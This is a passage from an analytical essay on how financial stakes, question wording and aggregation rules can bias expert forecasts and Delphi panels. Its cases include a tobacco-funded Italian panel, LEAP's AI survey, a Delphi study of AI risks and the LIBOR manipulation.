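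Suppose 50 economists agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1%, a 20% chance of being 3%, a 10% chance of being 0%, and a 10% chance of being 4%. If they cared only about accuracy, all 50 would forecast 2%. Now suppose they care only about publicity, and those who are right share one prize. If all 50 forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of one-fiftieth of the prize, an expected 0.8%. Someone who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of the whole prize, an expected 10%. Economists keep switching until 20 forecast 2%, 10 forecast 1%, 10 forecast 3%, 5 forecast 0%, and 5 forecast 4%. Everyone can then expect 2% of the prize, and nobody gains by switching.

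A reader would think these economists disagreed widely, although they all hold the same opinion. The average forecast would still be 2%, which fits the newsletter's records, where the consensus was more accurate over 20 years than almost every individual forecaster.

Laster and colleagues also found that independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while economists at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. Mitchell and Pearce found a consistent pattern in interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. Ashiya found a similar pattern in Japan, where research institutes, which benefit most from publicity, made the most extreme forecasts. Trading companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, made the least extreme and the most accurate forecasts for the year ahead.

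In AI, this incentive applies most to people who forecast under their own names, such as founders, consultants and campaigners, because anonymous panellists can't become famous for a correct forecast. But a single large prize for the most accurate answer would give panellists the same incentive, and the range of their answers would no longer show how uncertain they were.

### How to tell the explanations apart

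Misreporting, motivated belief, self-selection and better information can each produce the same gap between the forecasts of an industry's experts and those of others. Observing how the gap responds when circumstances change can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Before the expert had a stake | When accuracy pays well | After the stake ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting | No gap | Gap shrinks or closes | Gap closes |
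| Sincere motivated belief | No gap | Gap mostly remains | Gap fades, perhaps slowly |
| Selection of optimists | Gap already there | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Better information | No gap | Gap remains, and the answers prove more accurate | Gap remains until the information is out of date |

The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting is a private statement that contradicts a public one. US regulators treated analysts' recommendations as suspect when they conflicted with the same analysts' internal memos. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) studies 50 cases identified in the settlement. Researchers without access to memos can compare two public statements by the same person. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares analysts' recommendations with the earnings forecasts they issued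 at the same time. An analyst who truly believes in a company should be optimistic in both, whereas one who wants to please a client can recommend the shares and keep the earnings forecast accurate. Lin and McNichols' results seem to fit the second kind of analyst better.

Timing can show whether a favourable view came before the financial interest. Between two and a half and three years before an offering, the future underwriter's analysts already rated companies 0.2 of a point more favourably than other analysts did, on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.5 in the six months after the offering and had fallen back to 0.2 nearly three years later. Roughly 0.2 of the gap therefore looks like a lasting difference of opinion or a long relationship with the client, while the other 0.3 appeared around the time of the offering and later disappeared. Even the temporary part may not be dishonest,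 because companies may hire a bank when its analyst likes them most.

Motivated belief is the hardest to identify because the expert is not hiding anything. The best sign is forecasts that still favor the experts' interests when misreporting would gain them almost nothing, as with Ito's exporters. Michaely and Womack describe how motivated belief might work among analysts. People who help to set the price of a company's shares get to know the company closely and may see it as special, as parents see their children. When the shares fall, they may think investors have made a mistake.

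Michaely and Womack also asked 26 finance professionals whether conflict of interest or selection explained the study's results. Twenty-three chose conflict of interest, including ten of the 13 investment bankers, who had reason to prefer selection, the more innocent explanation. But the options did not include sincere self-deception, and the respondents were guessing at other people's motives.

### The tests applied to AI company staff

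AI company staff show a pattern similar to that of the underwriters' analysts. Their answers were close to other experts' on LEAP's measurable questions, but differed on Pew's question about whether AI would do good, which can't be scored for accuracy. Deliberate misreporting would produce this pattern, but so would honest disagreement, which is also most likely where evidence is scarce. To tell the two apart, an organiser could offer a random half of the company staff a large payment for accuracy on the same questions. If the two halves gave matching answers, misreporting would be an unlikely explanation.

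Misreporting is also unlikely in an anonymous survey because it brings little reward. Anthropic's poll of its own staff is a less clear case, because the company published the results shortly before its share sale. Each answer still had little influence on the overall figure, but the whole sample was staff, who all gained if that figure impressed investors. Internal forecasts that staff had written for planning would be better evidence of what they believed. If those matched the poll, investors could rule out exaggeration, though not shared wishful thinking.

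Selection has the most direct support at Anthropic, where many early employees expected powerful AI before they owned any shares. LEAP could test selection across the industry by recording when its panellists change jobs. If an academic's forecasts rise only after she joins an AI company, selection can't explain the rise, although it may come from something she learned there rather than from her financial interest.

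To test for motivated belief, researchers would most need to know how much each person has at stake. Suppose two engineers do the same work with the same access to unreleased models, but one owns ten times as many shares because she joined two years earlier. If engineers with more shares are consistently more optimistic, differences in information can't easily explain it. Early recruits may have been more optimistic from the start, so researchers would also need to know what both engineers thought before they joined. The published results of the AI surveys discussed so far do not break answers down by shareholding.

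Employees' share sales show little about what they expect from AI. An employee who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 may still sell half of her shares to buy a house, or because nearly all her savings are in one company.

### Gains from sounding alarmed

All of these tests become harder if company staff can gain from alarm as well as optimism. In the model, *b* is positive for an expert who profits from a high answer and negative for one who profits from a low answer. Most company staff probably gain from high answers on questions about AI's abilities, but the sign of *b* is unclear on questions about AI's dangers. An employee may understate a risk to avoid regulation or bad publicity, or overstate it because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Overstating a risk may also help the company if it leads to strict rules, which may burden small competitors more than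 a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers. Those researchers' budgets also depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

Two employees of one company can therefore misreport in opposite directions. Suppose 20 employees all privately think that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, but ten report 5% and ten report 15%. Their average is 10%, the same as if they had all answered honestly. If outside experts also average 10%, the organiser will find no affiliation effect, even though every employee has misreported. Grace and colleagues found that industry and academic respondents gave the same median risk of extinction, but that doesn't rule out misreporting that cancels out in this way.

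An alarming forecast can also be reasonable if the forecaster thinks underestimating a risk does more harm than overestimating it. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers this kind of asymmetry as a simpler explanation than strategy for forecasts that lean one way. Suppose a safety researcher thinks any number of serious AI incidents from 0 to 100 is equally likely next year, and that each incident she fails to predict does three times as much harm as each one she predicts that doesn't happen. Her best forecast is 75, because the true number is then three times as likely to fall below her forecast as above it. A colleague who agrees about the probabilities but considers both errors equally bad would forecast 50, so two honest forecasters can give different answers even if neither has a financial stake.

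An organiser can prevent some of this confusion by asking for a range of probabilities instead of a single best guess, since both researchers would then describe the same range from 0 to 100. Opposite biases within a company are easier to see if the organiser reports the answers of safety and commercial staff separately. Asking each employee to rate her own company's model and a competitor's on the same evidence would also help. An employee who wants to sound alarmed would probably rate both as dangerous, while one who wants to protect her employer would probably rate mainly the competitor's as dangerous.

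## Who writes the questions and sets the consensus rule

Experts on a panel can agree only with the statements they are given, and organisers report a consensus only if enough of the panel agrees. The people who draft the statements and set the threshold can therefore shape the result even if every expert answers honestly. When a company pays for the exercise, the drafting deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of experts.

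### An Italian panel on smoke-free products

In 2022 Philip Morris Italia paid for a Delphi study of what Italian experts thought about e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and other smoke-free products. It was separate from the international Philip Morris study that screened experts by their willingness to work with tobacco companies. *Delphi consensus methodology to gauge expert perspectives on smoking prevention* (Caponnetto, Contursi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a committee of five specialists met online in July and drafted 38 statements. The five then joined 15 other experts from Italian scientific societies on a panel whose members anonymously scored each statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

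A statement reached consensus if more than 85% of its scores fell within a single band (1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9). Seventeen statements did so in the first round. The committee withdrew two because opinions diverged too widely and reworded the other 19 for a second vote, in which seven more reached consensus. The total was 24 of 38 statements.

| Statement, in short | Largest share in one band | Result |
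|---|---|---|
| Helping smokers move to less damaging products is a valid public health strategy | 52.9% | No consensus |
| Smoke-free products may reduce the harm of smoking | 56.8% | No consensus |
| E-cigarettes work as well as drugs for quitting | 64.7% | No consensus |
| Long-term studies must confirm whether the products reduce disease | 88.2% | Consensus |
| Public health policy should include accurate information about the products | 100% | Consensus |
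| The media spread a lot of disinformation about the products' risks | 100% | Consensus |
| Regulators should review independent and industry evidence "without prior preconceptions" | 100% | Consensus |

The panel did not endorse the claims that matter most to a company selling these products, that they reduce harm and help people quit. It did endorse telling smokers about the products. Few doctors would vote against accurate information, and anyone who opposed reviewing evidence "without prior preconceptions" would seem to favour prejudice. But a company can use such statements to tell a health ministry that Italian experts want smokers to hear about its products, without adding that the same experts were split over whether the products help.

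Some statements tied a popular claim to a contested one. One was that giving up nicotine altogether remains the gold standard, and that doctors should reserve alternative products for adults who want to go on smoking. A doctor who cared only about the first half had to accept or reject both. Two other statements differed only in whether regulators or the medical community should review the industry's evidence. Both counted toward the total of 24, though they expressed nearly the same opinion. Because the drafters decide how finely to divide a subject, "24 of 38" is a poor measure of how much the experts agreed.

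The list included no statement that smoke-free products are dangerous in themselves or that the government should tax them like cigarettes. Panel members could suggest additional statements in the first round, but the list had 38 statements at both the start and the end. The committee had, however, set out to cover topics on which its own members disagreed or did not strongly agree.

### Rewording and interpretation

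The committee reworded the statements between rounds, whereas organisers of a Delphi study usually repeat them unchanged. Seven statements passed at the second attempt, but nobody could tell how much of this was because experts had changed their minds and how much was because the new wording was easier to accept.

Caponnetto and colleagues blame wording for several of the failures. They plausibly suggest that some members misread the phrase "exclusive use" and that others objected to an inaccurate paraphrase of the US Food and Drug Administration. They also attribute the failure of two statements on regulation to the phrase "all smokers", which appears in neither statement as printed. They do not look for misreadings among the statements that passed, although members could have misread those just as easily.

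Caponnetto and colleagues conclude that the panel as a whole clearly recommended helping adults who would otherwise go on smoking to switch to less damaging products. The votes don't fully support this, since only about half of the panel scored in the same band on whether helping smokers switch is a valid public health strategy. Caponnetto and colleagues point to the consensus on the two-part statement about the gold standard, but members may have supported that statement because of its first half.

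The 100% figures are also odd. The published table gives exactly 100% for every statement settled in the first round, including the two that the committee withdrew because opinions diverged. One of these was that switching completely to smoke-free products is equivalent to quitting. If the whole panel had scored it in one band, it should have counted as a consensus, perhaps a unanimous rejection. If opinions did diverge, the 100% is a mistake, and the other first-round figures may be too. The 17 statements that passed in that round presumably cleared 85%, but they may not have been unanimous.

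### What the threshold does

Caponnetto and colleagues count the 85% threshold as a strength because most Delphi studies use a lower one. In this case it did work against the sponsor. The same votes would have given quite different totals under other rules:

| Share of scores needed in one band | Statements reaching consensus |
|---|---|
| More than 90% | 19 |
| More than 85% (the rule used) | 24 |
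| More than 80% | 26 |
| More than 75% | 31 |
| More than 70% | 33 |

With a 75% threshold, the panel would have agreed that smoke-free products are a practical and acceptable alternative for people who would otherwise smoke. A threshold protects readers only if organisers set it before seeing the votes.

The bands also affect which statements pass. The second-round percentages suggest that 17 people voted. If 14 of them score a statement 9 and three score it 6, it fails despite an average of 8.5, because only 82% of the scores are in the top band. If 15 score it 7 and two score it 1, it passes with an average of 6.3.

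A strict threshold also lets a minority block consensus. If the rule requires more than 85% agreement, three dissenters are enough on a panel of 20, because 17 out of 20 is exactly 85%. Suppose that a government panel of 20 includes three people from frontier AI companies and votes on whether developers must pass outside safety tests before releasing a model. If those three vote no and the other 17 vote yes, the organisers will report no consensus, and a minister may conclude that the experts are divided. The same rule that kept a tobacco company's favoured claims out of the Italian results would block a proposal that AI companies dislike. Organisers can limit this power by publishing the full distribution of scores, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

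### How well the safeguards worked

Philip Morris, the sponsor, had no say in who joined the Italian panel. The organisers chose the members from representatives named by the scientific societies that accepted their invitation. Caponnetto and colleagues concede, however, that the funding may have put some people off. They argue that the Delphi method minimises any selection bias, but repeated voting cannot add the opinions of people who stayed away. A sponsor also has less need to pick people if those available already favour its approach. The affiliations on the paper include a University of Catania centre for "the Acceleration of Harm Reduction". This is no sign of bad faith, since people who study a subject usually have views on it, but it is a reason to want a sceptic among the drafters.

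Anonymous voting let members disagree with their colleagues and the sponsor without embarrassment, and the failed statements suggest that they did. It also hid how the five drafters voted, though this probably made little difference, because their influence came from wording the statements. On a full panel of 20, a statement needed 18 votes to exceed 85%. With all five drafters in favour, it needed 13 of the other 15, the same number it would have needed if the drafters had not voted.

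The committee drafted and reworded the statements and prepared the final opinion, the steps that most needed an outsider. An independent methodologist analysed the responses, which should have kept the sponsor's interests out of the counting. The experts also received scientific literature to read before they voted. The organisers date their literature search to May 2023, six months after the last vote, so that search cannot have been the source of the reading.

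The team's most useful safeguard was publishing every statement, including those that failed to reach consensus. This lets readers see that the panel did not support the main claims about the products, whatever the paper concludes.

### LEAP's three versions of 2030

The organisers of AI surveys also choose which answers respondents can give, even when no company is paying. In the first wave of LEAP, in mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave panellists no "none of these" option. In the slow version, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some modern homes.

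Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and that putting it at the bottom of the scale might push answers towards faster progress. A panellist who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose "slow progress", a scenario that included coffee-making robots. One of the LEAP researchers replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so the slow one covered anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. Some panellists had instead complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding scenarios would also have lengthened an already long question, and tired respondents give worse answers.

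Events have weakened part of Bouchard's complaint. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in the Riemann proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. But nobody knew this in mid-2025, and organisers who leave out an outcome because they think it unlikely build their own forecast into the question.

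The institute also presented a predicted share of votes as a probability, a second problem that took longer to spot. It had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Its report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In the same way, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

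*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that the probability an expert gives a scenario can differ widely from the share of the panel she expects to vote for it. In an example adapted from titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would vote "rapid" if it happened, and 20% would do so even if it didn't, because people disagree about what they have seen. She should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to vote "rapid". If she instead expected 23% of the panel to vote "rapid", the same assumptions would imply that she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering, since at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it.

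The institute had corrected its report by 2 December 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The 28% for the slow scenario is likewise a predicted share of votes, not a 28% chance that AI would level off. The old wording had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still reported "only a 23% chance" that December.

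The institute asked the question this way because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward the panellists who predicted them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that a panellist who will see rapid progress whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. He added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal accepted as a fair point about one question out of 18.

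Asking people to predict the panel's vote may also discourage exaggeration, because a company employee earns more by predicting the others accurately than by talking up AI. But it can hide honest disagreement between company staff and academics. Suppose company staff give rapid progress a 40% chance and academics 15%, and both expect 60% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Company staff will predict that 36% of the panel votes "rapid" and academics will predict 26%, so a 25-point gap in belief becomes a 10-point gap in the answers. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that the two groups expect the same future.

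The wording has since improved. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This gave respondents a definite event to forecast, although their answers still depended partly on what they thought of the panel. titotal proposed asking each expert directly for their own probability and adding questions about the panel that organisers can score.

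### What a set of scenarios leaves out

LEAP's scenarios differed in how capable AI became, and the instructions set aside regulation and slow adoption. None of the scenarios included investors withdrawing their money, a government halting development, or one company pulling far ahead of the rest. Each omission suits some group. AI never stalls in these scenarios, so AI companies have a better product to sell in every one. People never lose control of AI either, which spares the companies an awkward subject but leaves out the outcome that safety campaigners most want governments to consider. There is no sign that the institute chose its scenarios to please anyone, and the LEAP researcher who replied to Bouchard said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities.

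Researchers also reuse scenarios written for earlier surveys. Karger and colleagues used LEAP's scenarios as conditions for their economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a wave in which panellists judged many of the risks under specific AI progress scenarios. When an official reads what experts expect "if progress is rapid", the forecast depends on what the scenario's writers counted as rapid.

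Critics of a survey's wording may have stakes too. In February 2026 the institute published a blog post describing superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) pointed out that the post omitted a caveat from the full report: many forecasters thought the benchmark's design favoured AI, so an early win would not prove that it forecast better than people. The criticism seems fair, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if customers believed that AI could replace them.

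### The same question asked in two ways

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

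The order of the questions may explain some of the 69-year gap. Before answering, the occupations group had considered truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers do not know how much each difference contributed to the gap.

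The form of the answer also changed the forecast. For the tasks question, the combined forecast was 17 years away when respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

Anyone who summarises such a survey has to choose which date to report. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, whereas Grace and colleagues charted them separately. With separate forecasts, an AI company could accurately quote 2047 (tasks) to its investors and 2116 (occupations) to a trade union. Changes over time are safer to quote than dates if the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier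 for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so respondents expected faster progress under either wording.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to question format. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. The LEAP researcher considered this a special difficulty of measuring low probabilities. Even so, a seemingly minor change in format lowered the median by a factor of 750,000, and no published gap between company staff and other experts is nearly that large.

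### Checks on drafting

Organisers can give the drafting to people who will not vote and whom the sponsor does not pay. Neutral drafters may be hard to find in a disputed field, so letting each side write some of the statements may be more practical. An anti-smoking group could have added to the Italian list a proposal to tax heated tobacco like cigarettes, and the vote on it would have been at least as informative as the votes on accurate information. On an AI panel, company staff could check the descriptions of current systems without controlling the final text. Using generative AI models to support the consensus-building, as in a form of Delphi study that Sarma and colleagues mention, would not remove the problem. If the panel is judging the AI industry, the company that made the model has a stake in the result.

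Publishing a question's wording lets outsiders find mistakes. Bouchard could spot the flaws in LEAP's question because the institute had printed it in full, and the institute corrected the second error within two weeks after Bouchard raised it. If it had published a draft before the first wave, critics might have caught both problems before hundreds of people answered. Organisers of a Delphi study should publish the consensus threshold and the rule for withdrawing statements along with the draft, and later explain each rewording.

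Organisers can also give different wordings to random halves of a panel, as Grace and colleagues did. The LEAP researchers say they are running such tests. These can show whether company staff react to a wording differently from academics, but only if the difference is large. LEAP's 76 industry members would split into groups of 38, and the margin of error for a yes-or-no question in a group that small is about 16 percentage points either way. A panel of 20 is too small to split. Its organisers could instead put a statement and its opposite far apart on the list to catch members who agree with whatever they read.

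A "none of these" option is easy to add. LEAP could have offered "slower than the slow scenario" and "faster than the rapid scenario". If panellists had expected few votes for either, Bouchard's worry about the range would have carried less weight. If they had expected many, the institute would have learned that its scenarios missed the futures its experts had in mind. A Delphi study could similarly include a box for rejecting a statement's premise. A doctor who wants smokers to have accurate information, but does not want the health ministry to promote smoke-free products, could then record that view without voting yes.

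## How individual answers become a group estimate

The rule organisers use to combine many answers into one figure determines how far a few people with a commercial stake can move that figure. In a Delphi study, where experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's, a minority can also influence what other people say.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

If a share *s* of a panel raises its answers by *d* points, the mean rises by *s* × *d*. When 4% of the members add 20 points, the mean rises by 0.8 points, and when 30% do, it rises by 6. The only limit on *d* is the end of the scale, so people who exaggerate more move the mean further.

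The median has half of the answers on each side. It depends on how many people answer high, but not on how high they go. In the worst case, everyone with a stake answers above everyone without one. The lower half of all the answers then comes entirely from the other members, who make up 1 − *s* of the panel, so the panel's median is the answer that exceeds a fraction

0.5 / (1 − *s*)

of the other members' answers. If 4% of the panel have a stake, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the others' answers to the 52nd. At 22% it moves to the 64th, and at 30% to the 71st. The first two shares come from real panels. Company staff made up 22% of LEAP's experts, and staff of frontier AI companies made up 4% of a Delphi panel on AI risks that reported in June 2026. A share of 30% means three members in ten.

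A trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the answers at each end and averages the rest. The table compares the three rules, with the trimmed mean dropping the top and bottom quarters. The panel's other members give answers spread evenly between 10% and 40%, so their mean and median are both 25%.

| Share with a stake | Mean, if they say 60% | Mean, if they say 100% | Trimmed mean, if they say 60% | Trimmed mean, if they say 100% | Median, either way |
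|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 26.4% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| 22% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 33.3% | 37.3% | 31.4% |

When 22% of the panel has a stake, trimming removes all of their answers, but the result still rises by about four points. This is because the rule also drops the lowest quarter of answers, all from other members, which would have offset the higher answers that remain. When the share is 30%, some answers from members with a stake remain after trimming, so the result rises further if those members exaggerate more.

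The median can change sharply when a panel is divided. If 11 of 21 members say 10% and ten say 40%, the median is 10%. If one of the 11 switches to 40%, the median becomes 40%, while the mean rises by only 1.4 points. The median can also fail to reflect a minority view that is correct. If 90 experts put the chance of a disaster at 5% and ten put it at 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 12.5%. An official would want the median if the ten had a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, but the mean if they had seen evidence that the others hadn't.

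For small probabilities, some analysts use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, point out that under such a rule a single answer of zero makes the group's answer zero too. A very low answer above zero also has a large effect. If 19 experts say 10% and one says 0.001%, the geometric mean is 6.3%, while the ordinary mean is 9.5%. If the one says 90% instead, the geometric mean is 11.2% and the ordinary mean is 14%. Compared with the ordinary mean, the geometric mean therefore gives more influence to an expert who wants to play down a danger and less to one who wants to play it up.

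### What feedback does between rounds

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody's answer affects anybody else's. In a Delphi study it can.

Ten experts estimate the chance of some event. Seven have no stake and answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The other three have a stake, and all answer 60%. The median of the seven is 25%, but the median of all ten is 32.5%, which the facilitator sends to everyone.

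Suppose the seven each move 30% of the way towards 32.5% and the three don't move. The lowest answer among the seven rises from 10% to 16.75%, the highest falls from 40% to 37.75%, and their median rises from 25% to 27.25%. Their range narrows from 30 points to 21. The median of all ten stays at 32.5%, so the organiser sees a steady group estimate with less disagreement around it, which looks like consensus. If the organiser discovered the three conflicts of interest after one more such revision and removed those answers, the group estimate would be 28.8%, almost four points above the seven's median before they saw the feedback.

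Sending out the mean would give the three more influence. The mean starts at 35.5%, then rises to 37.7% after the first revision and 39.7% after the second, because it goes up each time the seven raise their answers. With enough rounds, everyone would end at 60%. If the median were sent out instead, the seven would never go above 32.5%.

Three experts who held firm because they knew more would have the same effect on the group estimate as three who were stubborn, and Delphi studies exist partly so that well-informed people can persuade the rest. Experts cannot tell knowledge from stubbornness by the figures alone, but the written reasons that many organisers circulate with them may help.

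People with a stake may also revise their answers between rounds, which makes an affiliation effect harder to detect. If all ten experts move 30% towards the median each time, the gap between the two groups' medians shrinks from 35 points in the first round to 24.5 in the second and 17 in the third. An analyst who split the final answers by employer would find about half of the original difference. Splits by employer should use first-round answers, because experts give those before seeing anyone else's. Later rounds can show which experts moved and how far.

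Real experts may move much less than 30%. After the Harvard and Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei surveys on the cost of nuclear reactors, 17 of the 55 experts met to discuss the reasons for their answers. Anadón and colleagues report that only a few changed their figures, and only slightly. The computer scientists in the OECD project did not change their scores at all.

If nobody changes their answer after the meeting, a participant with a stake can affect only one answer, and the simple formulas hold. But the meeting cannot have spread much knowledge either. If industry experts gave higher costs because they knew more about licensing and overruns, as Anadón and colleagues suspect, they apparently did not convince the academics at the meeting. The 17 experts had already committed to figures, and experts who had not might have been easier to persuade.

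### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Between rounds, experts saw histograms of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments, and comment summaries written with the help of language models. Each expert's previous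 answers were already filled in, so they stayed the same unless the expert changed them.

With no new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and centralisation of power at 18.0%. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%. The experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable to these risks. They gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

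Of the 272 experts, 227 said what kind of organisation they worked for. Nine (4%) were at frontier AI companies, 30 were at other companies, and 156 were at universities or other research organisations. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 authors work there. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

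The researchers acknowledge that some authors who served as panellists may hold posts with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how much those interests could influence the results.

Anonymity removes some pressures, but it does nothing to limit a person who wants to mislead, because an anonymous answer counts as much in the average as a signed one.

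The company staff have limited influence because there are only nine of them. If all nine had lowered their answers by ten points, the mean of the 227-member panel would have fallen by 0.4 points. But experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, so no risk received scores from the whole panel, and on some subjects nine people would be a sizeable share of the raters.

| Risk still above 10% with precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Experts claiming the subject | Nine people as a share of them |
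|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 | 8% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 | 26% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 | 14% |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | 80 | 11% |

If all nine had rated inequality and unemployment, each would have needed to skew their answer by only about seven points to move that risk across the 10% threshold. The shift needed was about eight points for environmental harm and about nine for the centralisation of power. There is no sign that anyone did this, and it is unlikely that all nine rated the same risk. Saeri and colleagues also warn that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks and has no special meaning. But the abstract gives the number of risks above 10%, so small shifts in the answers can change a headline figure.

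The risk figures are also means, which give extreme answers more weight than medians do. The ratings of vulnerability and responsibility are medians, which nine people could hardly have changed. Those nine could therefore have influenced the probabilities of catastrophe more than the finding that AI developers bear the most responsibility.

Because the paper reports only aggregate results, readers also can't see whether company staff answered differently. The team has put its data online, and outsiders can make that comparison if the files link answers to types of employer. With only nine company staff, though, a difference would have to be very large to mean much.

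Other interests were better represented. Staff of Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risk and would gain customers from stricter rules, co-wrote the study. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people rating their own specialism may be unusually worried about it, as may the experts who nominated themselves for the panel. They add that subject experts often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe far more strictly than this study did, in one case as 800 million deaths. The choice of who counts as an expert probably affected this study's figures more than the nine company employees could have.

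### How banks moved a trimmed mean

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) shows what can happen when every member of a panel has a stake. It was a set of daily interest rates covering ten currencies and 15 loan lengths. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it.

To set LIBOR, each bank on a panel estimated the interest it would have to pay to borrow from other banks that morning, whether or not it had borrowed anything. This was in effect an expert elicitation repeated every working day, in which each expert judged their own employer. The panels were small, ranging in 2012 from 18 banks for the dollar to six for the Danish krone, according to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013). Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 members, and the organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the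 other eight.

Barclays was on the panel, and its traders held contracts that gained or lost value with the published rate. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, reported in its *Final Notice* (2012) that traders asked the colleagues who submitted the dollar estimates for high or low figures at least 173 times between January 2005 and May 2009. The FSA checked 111 of these requests against the estimates that Barclays then gave. About 70% of the estimates fitted the request, 14% went against it, and the rest were unclear.

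Some estimates would have fitted by chance, but the emails leave little doubt about the cause. In March 2006 one submitter told a trader he was submitting 90, although 91 was "what I should be posting". The figures are in hundredths of a percentage point, or basis points. Another submitter admitted adjusting estimates by one or two basis points to meet requests, though he still thought Barclays could have borrowed at the rates he gave. Adjustments this small are very hard to detect.

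The traders also understood the trimming. Two of them asked for estimates so extreme that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average. An example shows why this worked even though the organisers ignored the figures they dropped.

Suppose sixteen banks submit 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%. The organisers drop the four lowest and four highest, and the remaining rates, 5.05% to 5.12%, average 5.085%. Now suppose the bank whose honest estimate is 5.09% submits 4.90% instead. The organisers drop its submission as one of the lowest four, but that brings the bank at 5.04% into the average. The published rate falls by about 0.6 of a basis point, to about 5.079%.

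In the same month, a Barclays trader wrote that his desk had about $80 billion tied to a single day's three-month rate. On that sum, 0.6 of a basis point over three months is worth about $1.25 million. In terms of the model of misreporting, a false answer brought a very large gain and, for years, almost no penalty.

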